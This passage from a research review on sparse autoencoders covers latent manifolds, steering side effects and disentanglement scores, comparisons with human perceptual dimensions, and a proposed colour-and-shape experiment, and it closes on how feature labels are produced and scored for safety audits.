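where the first sum covers every pair of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Grouping latents with strong couplings of either sign can find both captured and shattered manifolds. "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents that never activate together would have a strongly negative coupling, which marks them as possible alternatives on one dimension.

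On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds most clearly in SAEs with about 8 to 16 active latents. In Llama, the researchers tested five ways of measuring the relation between latents, using the top three latents for each of colour, day and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three sets well, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is, but the cosine similarity of decoder directions did not. The test used only nine latents, though, and Engels and colleagues had used cosine similarity to find the circles in GPT-2.

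The Ising method, applied to a whole BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, related to uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. But they call such grouping a workaround, because latents with mixed selectivity blur the couplings. Strong couplings can also have other causes. For example, latents for computer code and for love poetry may exclude each other only because the two rarely appear in the same text.

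Researchers who already know the concept can avoid the grouping problem. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a probe that takes activations labelled with a value, such as a year. It finds which functions of that value can be read linearly from the activations, then the directions that carry them. Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B using 29,503 songs, films and books, half of them held back for testing. It found a curve for release dates on which the decades were roughly linearly separable. Adding vectors that traced the curve changed the release years the model gave. The method needs labelled examples, so it could not have found the group for scientific uncertainty.

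Groups of latents may match human dimensions better than single latents do. A colour group would contain both hue and lightness, which people tend to perceive together, and shape would have a separate group. Pictures that combine every colour with every shape would test this, since couplings should be strong within each group and weak between groups.

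## Whether changing one feature leaves other concepts alone

Researchers use steering to test whether colour latents can change while the model's treatment of shape stays the same. They set a latent to a chosen value and observe what changes in the model. Strong couplings among colour latents and weak ones between colour and shape latents are not enough to tell, because they only describe how the latents behave on ordinary inputs.

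Steering is the closest equivalent in a model to Garner's filtering task, because the researcher changes the latent for one concept and checks whether another concept shifts. However, Garner's participants saw ordinary stimuli, whereas steering changes the activation directly, often to a value that no input would produce. The participants were also told to ignore one dimension, while a model usually gets no such instruction. Finally, interference often makes people answer slowly but still correctly, which can't happen in a model.

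### Sentences with four known concepts

To measure whether changing one feature affects other concepts, researchers need text in which they know every concept that could change. Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates sentences with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is passive, past, neutral and news. The training set had 382,459 sentences. The researchers varied the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, from 0 to 1 by including more training sentences that had both. They left the concepts uncorrelated in the 1,007 test sentences.

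The experiments used ReLU and TopK SAEs trained on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, along with SpADE, a distance-based type that Hindupur and colleagues designed. They also used sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) trained on the last layer, which learn from the differences between two sentences' activations.

Two scores describe how the latents divide up the concepts. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the concepts from the latents and recorded how much each latent contributed. If pᵢⱼ is the share of latent i's contribution that goes to concept j, the latent's disentanglement is

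Dᵢ = 1 + Σ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ, summed over the concepts j

With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, a latent that helps to predict only tense scores 1. One that helps equally with tense and sentiment scores 0.5, and one that helps equally with all four scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to a concept, using the share qᵢⱼ of its prediction that comes from each latent:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ, summed over the latents i

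It is 1 if a single latent does all the work and falls as more latents share it.

Disentanglement was high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low because feature splitting typically spread each concept over about ten latents. From these scores, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering the top latent for a concept might change that concept too little but would not affect the others.

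### Steering one concept and measuring the rest

For each value of each concept, such as "past tense", the researchers chose the latent whose activation correlated best with it. They set this latent to five times its highest activation in the training data and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. They also added back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that only the steering could cause a change.

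Let Δ(i→j) be the change in value j after steering the latent for value i. Then

selectivity of latent i = |Δ(i→i)| / Σ |Δ(i→j)|

independence of value i = |Δ(i→i)| / Σ |Δ(j→i)|

Both sums run over the values of the other concepts, so "present" doesn't count against "past". Selectivity is high if a latent changes little besides its own concept, and independence is high if the latents for other concepts have little effect on this one. A score of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the unintended effects combined. The table gives the average scores.

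| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M independence | Pythia-70M selectivity | Gemma-2-2B independence | Gemma-2-2B selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

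Steering generally raised the intended value, but it also changed many unrelated ones. Selectivity scores look worse than they would for a single pair of concepts because they add up many small effects. The score for "past tense" covers nine values of other concepts, so a past-tense latent with a selectivity of 0.25 changes each of them, on average, by 44% as much as it changes tense. At a selectivity of 0.84, that average falls to 13%. The best individual latents scored above the averages, as high as 1.29.

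Stronger correlations in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective. For TopK SAEs, selectivity fell in Pythia and rose in Gemma. Spillover therefore can't come only from concepts that occurred together in training. But when science and positive sentiment always occurred together, steering tended to change several concepts in the models' text. A TopK latent for science led Gemma to continue "Once upon a time" with a girl who had a genetic disorder. After training with the complete correlation, the girl had a heart condition and was brave.

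The experiment covers two small models and four concepts in artificial sentences, so it doesn't show how often steering spills over in ordinary text. One might expect concepts to be easier to separate in such simple data, which makes the failure more informative. But the ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse. About half of their latents were active at once, versus under 1% in the public SAEs the researchers used for comparison, so the TopK results are a better guide to SAEs in common use. Setting a latent to five times its maximum may also push the activation off any curved shape it normally lies on.

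### Effects that add and still spill over

Mueller and colleagues also asked whether two steered latents interfere with each other's effects. If they don't, the effect of steering both should equal the sum of their separate effects:

Δ(i and j→i) = Δ(i→i) + Δ(j→i)

The researchers call latents that meet this condition disjoint. They steered the latents for science and positive sentiment together with unrelated ones, at five strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. The sums predicted the actual changes almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for all three types of SAE in both models. A high R² was close to guaranteed for the SSAEs, because the steering and the probe were both on the last layer, where no later processing could make the changes interact. The other SAEs were on the middle layer, so their high R² is evidence that the model's later layers kept the changes largely separate.

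The effects of steering two latents can add exactly even when each latent substantially changes the other's concept. Suppose a past-tense latent raises the log-odds of "past" by 3 and of "positive" by 1, while a positive-sentiment latent raises "positive" by 2 and "past" by 0.5. Steering both raises "past" by 3.5 and "positive" by 3, which are the sums of the separate effects.

An approximation in Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, explains how both can happen. Let d be a latent's decoder direction and α the amount of it that a researcher adds to the activation. For a small change, any later quantity u in the model, such as the log-odds of "positive", changes by about

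Δu ≈ α (g · d)

where g describes how sensitive u is to each entry of the activation. If the researcher adds two directions, the formula gives the sum of their effects. Each direction leaves u alone only if it is perpendicular to g, and nothing in the SAE's objective requires that.

For human dimensions such as colour and shape, psychologists usually expect tests of selective attention and of additive dissimilarity ratings to give the same result. Additivity therefore counts as evidence that people treat the dimensions as separate. In these models, however, latents could pass the corresponding additivity test almost perfectly and still fail the test of leaving other concepts alone. The parallel is loose, because the model test adds changes inside the model rather than ratings.

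### Why a change spreads

Overlap between decoder directions is at most part of the reason that changing one feature affects others. In each of four models, Duan added the decoder directions of 300 latents, one at a time, and counted how many latents in a later layer changed noticeably. In GPT-2 small, directions that lay close to others changed more later latents, with a rank correlation of 0.47. When Duan used measurements like this to choose latents in advance, those predicted to cause little disturbance caused about 13% less, relative to their effect on the output, than those predicted to cause a lot. But closeness was a poor predictor of how many latents changed in Pythia-70M. There and in Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was the size of a direction's direct effect on the model's output scores.

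The overlap between two directions also matters only when both latents are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between latents i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

ρᵢⱼ is the cosine between the decoder directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their values on those inputs. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, and the latents are active together on 2% of inputs with an average product of 4, their effective interference is 0.3 × 0.02 × 4 = 0.024. If two latents are never active together, their effective interference is zero, even if their directions have a cosine of 0.6. The paper calls this kind of overlap unrealised.

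In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams found that tighter constraints on the architecture reduced overlap mainly between latents that were active together. This is efficient for reconstruction but may suit steering poorly, because a researcher who turns on a latent where it is normally off can combine overlapping latents that were never active together in training. Effective interference measured on ordinary text could therefore underestimate the spillover from steering. It also describes only how latents combine in the reconstruction. A positive value means that two latents lengthen the reconstructed vector together, and a negative value means that they partly cancel. Costa and Tolooshams warn that neither implies harm to the model's behaviour.

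Changing one SAE latent can also affect a second latent more than changing the second affects the first. Adding latent j's decoder direction, dⱼ, changes latent i's pre-activation by an amount that depends on wᵢ · dⱼ, where wᵢ is latent i's encoder direction. The reverse effect depends on wⱼ · dᵢ, which can differ considerably. Human dimensions can be asymmetric in a similar way, as with the pitch and consonant of a syllable.

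If overlap causes spillover, reducing it should help. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, added a penalty on the squared cosines between decoder directions. They derived a limit on how far the result of changing one latent can depart from a perfectly isolated change. The part of the limit that comes from the intervention is proportional to

δ²(n − 1)μ

where δ is the size of the change, n is the number of latents and μ is the average squared cosine between two decoder directions. Their SAE had 65,536 latents for activations with 2,304 entries. With so many directions in that space, (n − 1)μ cannot be less than 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27. This corresponds to a typical cosine of only 0.02, but each latent overlaps with 65,535 others. A wide SAE can therefore make the overlaps small but can't remove them.

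The researchers trained the SAE with this penalty and then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around it on mathematical problems. They found 12 latents for male first names and swapped one for another in 30 word problems, which gave 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the model used the new name 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty, and it solved the problems about equally well. In one further test, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman but still reached the right answer.

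Only the strongest penalty preserved more of the original wording than no penalty did, at 77.3% compared with 76.3%. The two weaker penalties preserved 74.6% and 73.0%. These figures are based on the longest sequence of tokens that the two answers shared in order. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a person's name has no bearing on the arithmetic, so the swap is an easy case for isolation. They also fine-tuned the language model, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to work with less overlap, not that the original model kept these concepts apart.

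### Latents that detect and latents that control

The latent that best detects a concept in a text may be the wrong one to steer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this with 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would most promote if the model converted it directly into output. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list. The output score measures how much turning up the latent raises the probability of a listed token after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

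Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in the early layers, and high output scores were common in the late layers. Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both. A latent in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When the researchers turned it up, the model eventually repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up moderately made the model write coherently about hair.

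Arad and colleagues report that discarding latents with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold, but part of that gain comes from the comparison they chose. On a public steering benchmark, their filtered latents from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.55, against 0.19 in the benchmark's original paper. Their own unfiltered latents scored 0.29, so filtering itself slightly less than doubled the score. At layer 31, filtering raised the score from 0.39 to 0.47. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.07 or more at both layers.

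Mueller and colleagues first steered latents chosen because they detect concepts. The low selectivity they found might have come from steering the wrong latents, so they repeated the experiment with latents chosen for their estimated influence on the final probes. The intended effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly.

A latent's effect can also depend on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared how the next-token scores changed. Few latents changed the scores in one consistent direction. They distinguish value-like latents, which carry stable information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like latents, which help with an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one task, the prompt gives the invented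 rule that every storpist is a stopin, and the model has to apply it to a new character. A latent that helps look up the rule will raise the score of "stopin" here, but of another word under another rule.

The effects of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered. The effects of value-like latents more often followed a pattern, but the pattern usually had several directions. Scattered effects aren't necessarily spillover, because a latent that only copies words has to promote different words in different contexts. But when a latent's effects are scattered, a researcher can't judge what it controls from its effect in one context.

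Duan's measurements suggest that results from small models may give too favourable an impression. The consistency score is 1 if steering a latent changes the output in the same direction in every context. In the groups of latents Duan compared, this score averaged at least 0.8 in Pythia-70M but only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs also differed between the models, so model size may not fully explain the difference.

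### Separating concepts with labelled examples

If changing a single SAE latent also affects other concepts, that doesn't show whether the model itself mixes the concepts or the SAE learned poor directions. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain regions, so they look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a different region does the reverse.

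Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied this test to small recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They removed parts of the network and calculated an index that is higher when each removal harms performance on one of these two tasks but not the other. In networks with a tanh activation function, the two abilities were partly separable along learned directions, but not along the axes of the neurons. Removing sets of neurons gave an index of 0.00. Removing sets of directions from a learned rotation of the activations gave 0.37, and this rose to 0.47 when the directions did not have to be perpendicular.

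Saha and colleagues found the same pattern in an image model, this time between content, such as objects and their shapes, and style, such as texture and colour palette. They learned a set of directions for each. A picture's nearest neighbours on the style directions shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours on the content directions. When they used sets of neurons instead of learned directions, the ratio was only 1.1. This suggests that the model keeps something close to shape and colour in separate sets of directions. However, they did not remove either set and check what the model could still do, as they had with the recurrent networks. They also learned the directions from pairs of pictures known to share content or style, whereas SAEs are trained without such pairs.

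In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs with methods that use labelled examples, testing all of them by intervention. The researchers might give the language model Llama2-7B the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the model's "continent" feature with the value it has for Tokyo. If the feature carries the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. With the prompt "People in Paris speak", the same replacement should leave the answer as French. The second prompt makes the test more like Garner's task, because the model must give one property while the researchers vary another.

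The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended answer changes correctly, the Iso score is the share in which the other answers stay the same, and the final score is their average:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Best supervised method | 60.1% | 65.6% |

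On questions that the model answers correctly, making no change would score about 50%, because every other answer would stay the same. The SAE therefore did no better than leaving the model unchanged, even though the researchers could select several latents for each property. It was an early SAE with 16,384 latents. The best method had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of intervention that the test uses. Its higher score still means that some of the SAE's spillover came from the SAE's choice of latents and not from the model.

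Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, and so were latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues use latitude and longitude as their example of independent parts, but in Llama2-7B, changing one also changed the other. This may be partly because the model gives both as numbers. Language and continent could be changed separately, even though knowing a city's continent makes it much easier to guess which languages people speak there.

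## Comparing learned features with human judgements

Testing whether a latent matches a dimension that people perceive requires data from people, because steering only measures what the latent does inside a model. Most of the human data on SAEs measure something simpler, whether people can recognise what a latent responds to.

### Predicting what activates a latent

The usual task is older than the current work on SAEs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit in a vision model and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) reused these answers in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* to check an automatic substitute for the participants, which picks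 the new image that looks most like the strongly activating ones. Using a related similarity score, they found that directions combining several neurons were easier to interpret than single neurons. However, they had human answers only for the single neurons, so the comparison depends on the automatic score.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-image task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it responds to. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. The first model had scored slightly higher in the original study, at 83% to 80%, but the second scored further above its new baseline, by about 26 percentage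 points compared with 23.

Colin and colleagues designed a task in which participants study nine images that strongly activate an SAE latent, with heatmaps showing where it is active, and then click where they expect it to be active in a new image. Participants therefore have no wrong image to rule out. Clicking on a spot with average activation scores 50, and clicking on the most active spot scores 100. If average activation is at the 70th percentile of the image, a click at the 85th percentile scores 75.

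The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants, some of whom described latents in words instead of clicking. For SAEs trained on six image models, the median click score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a model trained on labelled photographs. CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from pictures paired with text, scored 79.7 and 71.4. People can therefore often predict where a latent will be active, at least for the latents tested, which were those that contributed most to classifying the images. Their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as participants who described latents were most confident about those from DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score.

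For language models, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested whether people could find the one short passage in a set of five that did not activate a given latent. Accuracy averaged 65% over 56 latents, compared with 20% for guessing, and reached 78% on passages where the latents were most active. One latent in seven scored below 30%. The judges were the researchers, and people with less experience of SAEs might do worse. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of randomly chosen latents from Pythia-70M at 52.8 out of 100, significantly higher than their ratings of neurons.

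People who can name what a latent responds to may still predict its activity inaccurately. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked people to work out what two image latents responded to and then estimate how active each would be in different parts of new images. Most participants correctly identified "branches" and "water", but their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.51 with the true values for branches and 0.63 for water. Only 7 of 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of the test images that did not activate the latent anywhere.

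### Recognisable and separable

A "red square" latent could score very well on these tasks, because a participant who had seen nine pictures of red squares would click on the red square in a new picture. The participant does not need to know whether the latent also responds to red circles or blue squares. High scores therefore show that people can recognise what activates a latent, not that the latent separates colour from shape.

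Some measures favour latents that combine dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a score for how similar a latent's activating images are to one another. In a test of the score, 71 people answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on a single thing. The majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time, from 55.7% when the two sets had nearly equal scores to 93.5% when their scores were far apart. The score therefore tracks what people mean by "focused". But red squares look more alike than red things in general, so a "red square" latent should score higher than a "red" latent, even though people can attend to redness alone.

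In SAEs trained on one layer of CLIP, the highest score rose from 0.66 to 1.00 as the SAEs became 64 times wider. Feature splitting would have this effect, since narrower latents respond to images that are more alike. A wider SAE also has more latents, which by itself makes a very high maximum more likely.

The clicking task has a different bias, towards latents that are active in small regions. Across the six models, click scores had a correlation of 0.91 with how concentrated the activity was. A latent that perfectly tracked the overall brightness of a picture might be active everywhere, leaving participants with no particular place to click.

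A latent that represents a dimension should also have meaningful intermediate values. Paulo and Belrose tested this by giving a language model five passages that all activated the latent and asking it to pick the one that did so more strongly or more weakly than the rest. The model picked out a weakly activating passage among strongly activating ones up to 51% of the time. When most of the passages activated the latent weakly, the model essentially never did better than guessing. They saw no clear evidence of latents whose values measure the degree of a property in a way this test would detect.

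### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

Researchers can also derive dimensions from people's judgements and compare them with a model's. In the odd-one-out task, participants see pictures of three objects and choose the one least like the other two. The third object affects which properties of the other two matter. A tomato goes with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

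Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, collected 1.45 million such choices about 1,854 objects. Their model, sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), describes each object by a list of numbers, one for each dimension. The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product of their lists:

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + … + xᵢₚxⱼₚ

The probability that a participant keeps i and j together and rejects k is

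exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

Fitting the model means finding the non-negative numbers that best predict people's choices, while an L1 penalty pushes most of them towards zero.

The resulting model had 49 dimensions, most of them easy to name, and a typical object had non-zero values on 14 of them. It predicted 63.7% of choices in a new test. Because people disagree with one another, no model could have exceeded about 67.3%. Later work with 4.7 million choices produced 66 dimensions.

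In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used the same method to derive dimensions from human judgements and from VGG-16, an image classifier. For each set of three images, they took the two with the most similar network activations as the simulated choice. They simulated 20 million choices and fitted a newer version of SPoSE to the human and simulated choices, which gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

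The human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched dimensions reached 0.80, but most pairs matched less well. Human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being an animal, while more of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed. Dimensions that seemed to match could still differ in what they covered. For example, the network's "animal" dimension was also high for cages and mesh, and very low for some animals.

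Language models can also take the odd-one-out test. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues collected choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. SPoSE produced 66 dimensions for each model, and these aligned strongly with the human ones. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), E, Du and colleagues used the 66 human dimensions to train Qwen3-VL models, which then predicted 56.2% to 57.0% of held-out human choices, compared with 33% for guessing. Because of this training, the result is not evidence that models develop such dimensions by themselves.

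Dimensions derived from odd-one-out choices are not necessarily separable in Garner's sense. The 66 SPoSE dimensions include separate ones for "red" and "circular or round", but a single one for "wood-related or brown". People can presumably judge whether something is wooden while ignoring its colour. But wooden objects are usually brown, so choices about photographs of ordinary objects give little basis for separating the two properties. SPoSE can therefore merge properties that occur together, much as an SAE can.

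### A shared assumption

SPoSE's constraints raise a problem for comparisons with SAEs. An SAE's latents are also sparse and usually non-negative, so the two methods may agree partly because they prefer the same kind of description. The four coloured shapes show how this can happen:

| Object | Code A: red, blue, square, circle | Code B: shared value, red or blue, square or circle |
|---|---|---|
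| Red square | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0.71, 0.71 |
| Red circle | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0.71, −0.71 |
| Blue square | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, −0.71, 0.71 |
| Blue circle | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, −0.71, −0.71 |

In both codes, two objects that share a colour or a shape have a dot product of 1, and two that share neither have a dot product of 0, so the model predicts the same choices from either code. Given a red square, a red circle and a blue circle, it predicts that people will keep the two red objects together 42% of the time, the two circles 42% of the time, and the red square and blue circle 16% of the time.

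Fitting SPoSE would produce code A, because code B contains negative numbers and would have a higher L1 penalty. Both codes fit the human choices equally well. Any data fitted with dot products have this ambiguity, because rotating all the objects' lists together leaves every dot product unchanged. If an SAE also had separate latents for red and blue, its match with SPoSE would be weak evidence that people represent the two colours on separate dimensions.

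Mahner and colleagues imposed sparsity and non-negativity on both the human and the VGG-16 dimensions, which may have contributed to the matches of up to 0.80 between individual dimensions. These shared constraints are unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.55, because it compares similarities, which do not depend on the choice of axes. For the same reason, that correlation provides no evidence about which axes people use. None of these comparisons used SAE latents, and an SAE would impose similar constraints.

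Removing the sparsity and non-negativity constraints does not solve the problem, because researchers must then choose the axes by another convention. Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, compressed a network's activations to predict people's similarity ratings without either constraint. Six dimensions explained about 60% of the variance in ratings of animals. To interpret these dimensions, the researchers rotated the axes to the directions in which the pictures varied most. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) fits network activations to odd-one-out choices with a penalty on squared weights. This also avoids assuming sparsity, but it measures overall agreement without identifying individual dimensions.

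A newer method, described in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), partly relaxes the constraints. It breaks a table of similarities down into dimensions and makes them sparse by requiring them to be non-negative. The dimensions matched those from methods designed for particular tasks, which suggests that an L1 penalty may not be needed for such results. But in simulations the method recovered the true dimensions less well when they were diffuse and overlapping. Any agreement between its results and an SAE's could therefore still arise because both favour sparse descriptions.

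Measuring similarity with city-block distance might help more, because these distances generally change when the axes are rotated, so people's choices could favour some axes over others. Zheng and colleagues also tried Euclidean distances, which predicted choices slightly less well than dot products, but rotation leaves both of those measures unchanged.

Garner's filtering task is more direct because it measures whether people can ignore a dimension. A search of arXiv found no study that applies Garner's tasks to SAE latents, though one may exist elsewhere.

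### A proposed experiment

The proposed experiment would test people and SAEs on the same pictures, using colour and shape as the separable pair and hue and brightness as the integral pair.

One set of 36 pictures would show a single object in every combination of six colours and six shapes. Another 36 would show a square in every combination of six hues and six levels of brightness. Shape has several dimensions, so the six shapes should vary along only one of them, such as from angular to rounded. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2021) describes a space of line drawings, based on similarity ratings by 62 people, in which aspect ratio, line curvature and orientation each have a direction. The values should be adjusted in a pilot study so that neighbouring ones are equally easy to tell apart on every dimension, because unequal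 steps can change how much the dimensions interfere with each other.

About 100 people would complete the baseline and filtering blocks of Garner's task, using four pictures from each set, to measure interference. They would also rate the dissimilarity of pairs of pictures from the full sets. These ratings give an additivity ratio:

A = d(both dimensions differ) / (d(only the first differs) + d(only the second differs))

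If each single difference has size 1, the ratio A is 2/2 = 1 under the city-block metric and 1.41/2 ≈ 0.71 under the Euclidean metric. People should show little interference and a ratio near 1 for colour and shape, but more interference and a ratio nearer 0.71 for hue and brightness.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on CLIP and DINOv2 activations for image patches. The proposed experiment would build on this setup by adding narrower SAEs, with perhaps 1,536 and 6,144 latents, and would train SAEs of each width with five random seeds. It should also vary L0, which affects how much latents mix factors.

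Three measures on the latents would correspond to the human tests:

- **Combination share.** For each latent, record its value on all 36 pictures in a set and divide the variance into a part due to colour, a part due to shape and a part due to their combination. A latent that responds equally to all red objects has a combination share of zero. One that responds only to red squares has a share of 71%, with 14% each for colour and shape.
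- **Additivity ratio.** Define the distance between two pictures as the sum of the absolute differences in their latent values, and calculate A as for people. If every colour and shape has its own equally strong latent, A is 1. If every combination has its own, A is 0.5.
- **Transfer.** Find the ten latents that best distinguish the hues at one level of brightness, train a probe on them, and test it at the other levels. A large drop in accuracy means that the latents' coding of hue depends on brightness. The same test applies to colour and shape.

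People and latents can usefully be compared by whether both have a lower additivity ratio for hue and brightness than for colour and shape. The sizes of their ratios can't be compared directly because the distance rule for latents is an assumption, so the ratios are not on the same scale.

To test whether the model itself uses the division found by the SAE, researchers could follow Stevens and colleagues' steering procedure and replace the values of the colour latents for a red square with those for a blue square. If the model does use the division, probes on its last layer should then classify the colour as blue and still classify the shape as square.

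The experiment also needs a control SAE trained on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Klindt and colleagues (2023) note that Bricken and colleagues used untrained models to ask whether interpretable directions come from the model or from the data. Such a network has learned nothing about colour or shape, but similar pictures can still produce similar activations, so an SAE could find recognisable latents in it. The control should use the same training images, widths, seeds and L0 values as the main SAEs.

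The hypotheses predict different patterns of results:

| Hypothesis | Colour and shape | Hue and brightness | Other widths, seeds and L0 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents match the dimensions people separate | Separate latents | Combined latents | Same difference between the pairs | Little or no difference between the pairs |
| The sparsity objective determines the latents | Separate or combined, depending on the settings | Same as colour and shape if the data statistics are alike | Results change with width and L0 | Similar to the trained network |
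| The model keeps every factor apart | Separate latents | Separate latents | Both pairs stay separate | Less separation than in the trained network |

Separate latents for colour and shape would fit all three hypotheses, so the result for hue and brightness matters most. If the SAEs combined hue with brightness but kept colour apart from shape, the cause could still be the training photographs, in which hue and brightness may vary less independently than colour and shape. Researchers could check this by training more SAEs on generated pictures in which the properties in each pair vary independently. If the difference disappeared, that would show it came from the statistics of the photographs. The original latents would still resemble human dimensions, but not because the model processes pictures as people do.

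The comparison also depends on the participants showing the expected interference. Burns's experiments suggest they may not, since variation in hue did not reliably slow people's reports of brightness. Variation in saturation did slow those reports, so saturation and brightness would be a sensible third pair. With several more pairs, researchers could test whether the dimensions that interfere most with each other in people are also those that latents combine most.

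## What a feature label can support in safety work

An auditor who uses an SAE to look for deception in a language model can't study thousands of latents one at a time and usually has only their labels. A rough label may be enough to suggest where to look, but the auditor needs a much better one before treating an inactive "deception" latent as evidence that the model is honest.

### How researchers produce and score labels

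A language model usually writes the label from excerpts that activate the latent. If the active tokens are "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the label should be something like "misspelled words".

A label based only on the excerpts that activate a latent most strongly may not fit its weaker responses. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore divided each latent's active examples into four groups by activation strength and took five from each.

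Scoring methods differ in what a language model predicts from the label. In detection scoring, it predicts which new texts activate the latent. In a variant called fuzzing, it predicts whether the latent is active on the marked tokens in a text. In simulation scoring, it estimates how active the latent is, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true activations.

Detection scoring penalizes overly broad labels only slightly, because the inactive texts usually come from a random sample. Suppose a latent responds only to the programming language Dart but is labeled "computer programming". If 5% of random texts are about programming, a scorer that follows the label will be right about every active text and 95% of the inactive ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 97.5%. The correct label would score 100%, only 2.5 points higher.

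Rare latents cause a different problem if all the test texts are sampled at random. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably mention neither, so the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score if the scorer predicts that the latent is always inactive.

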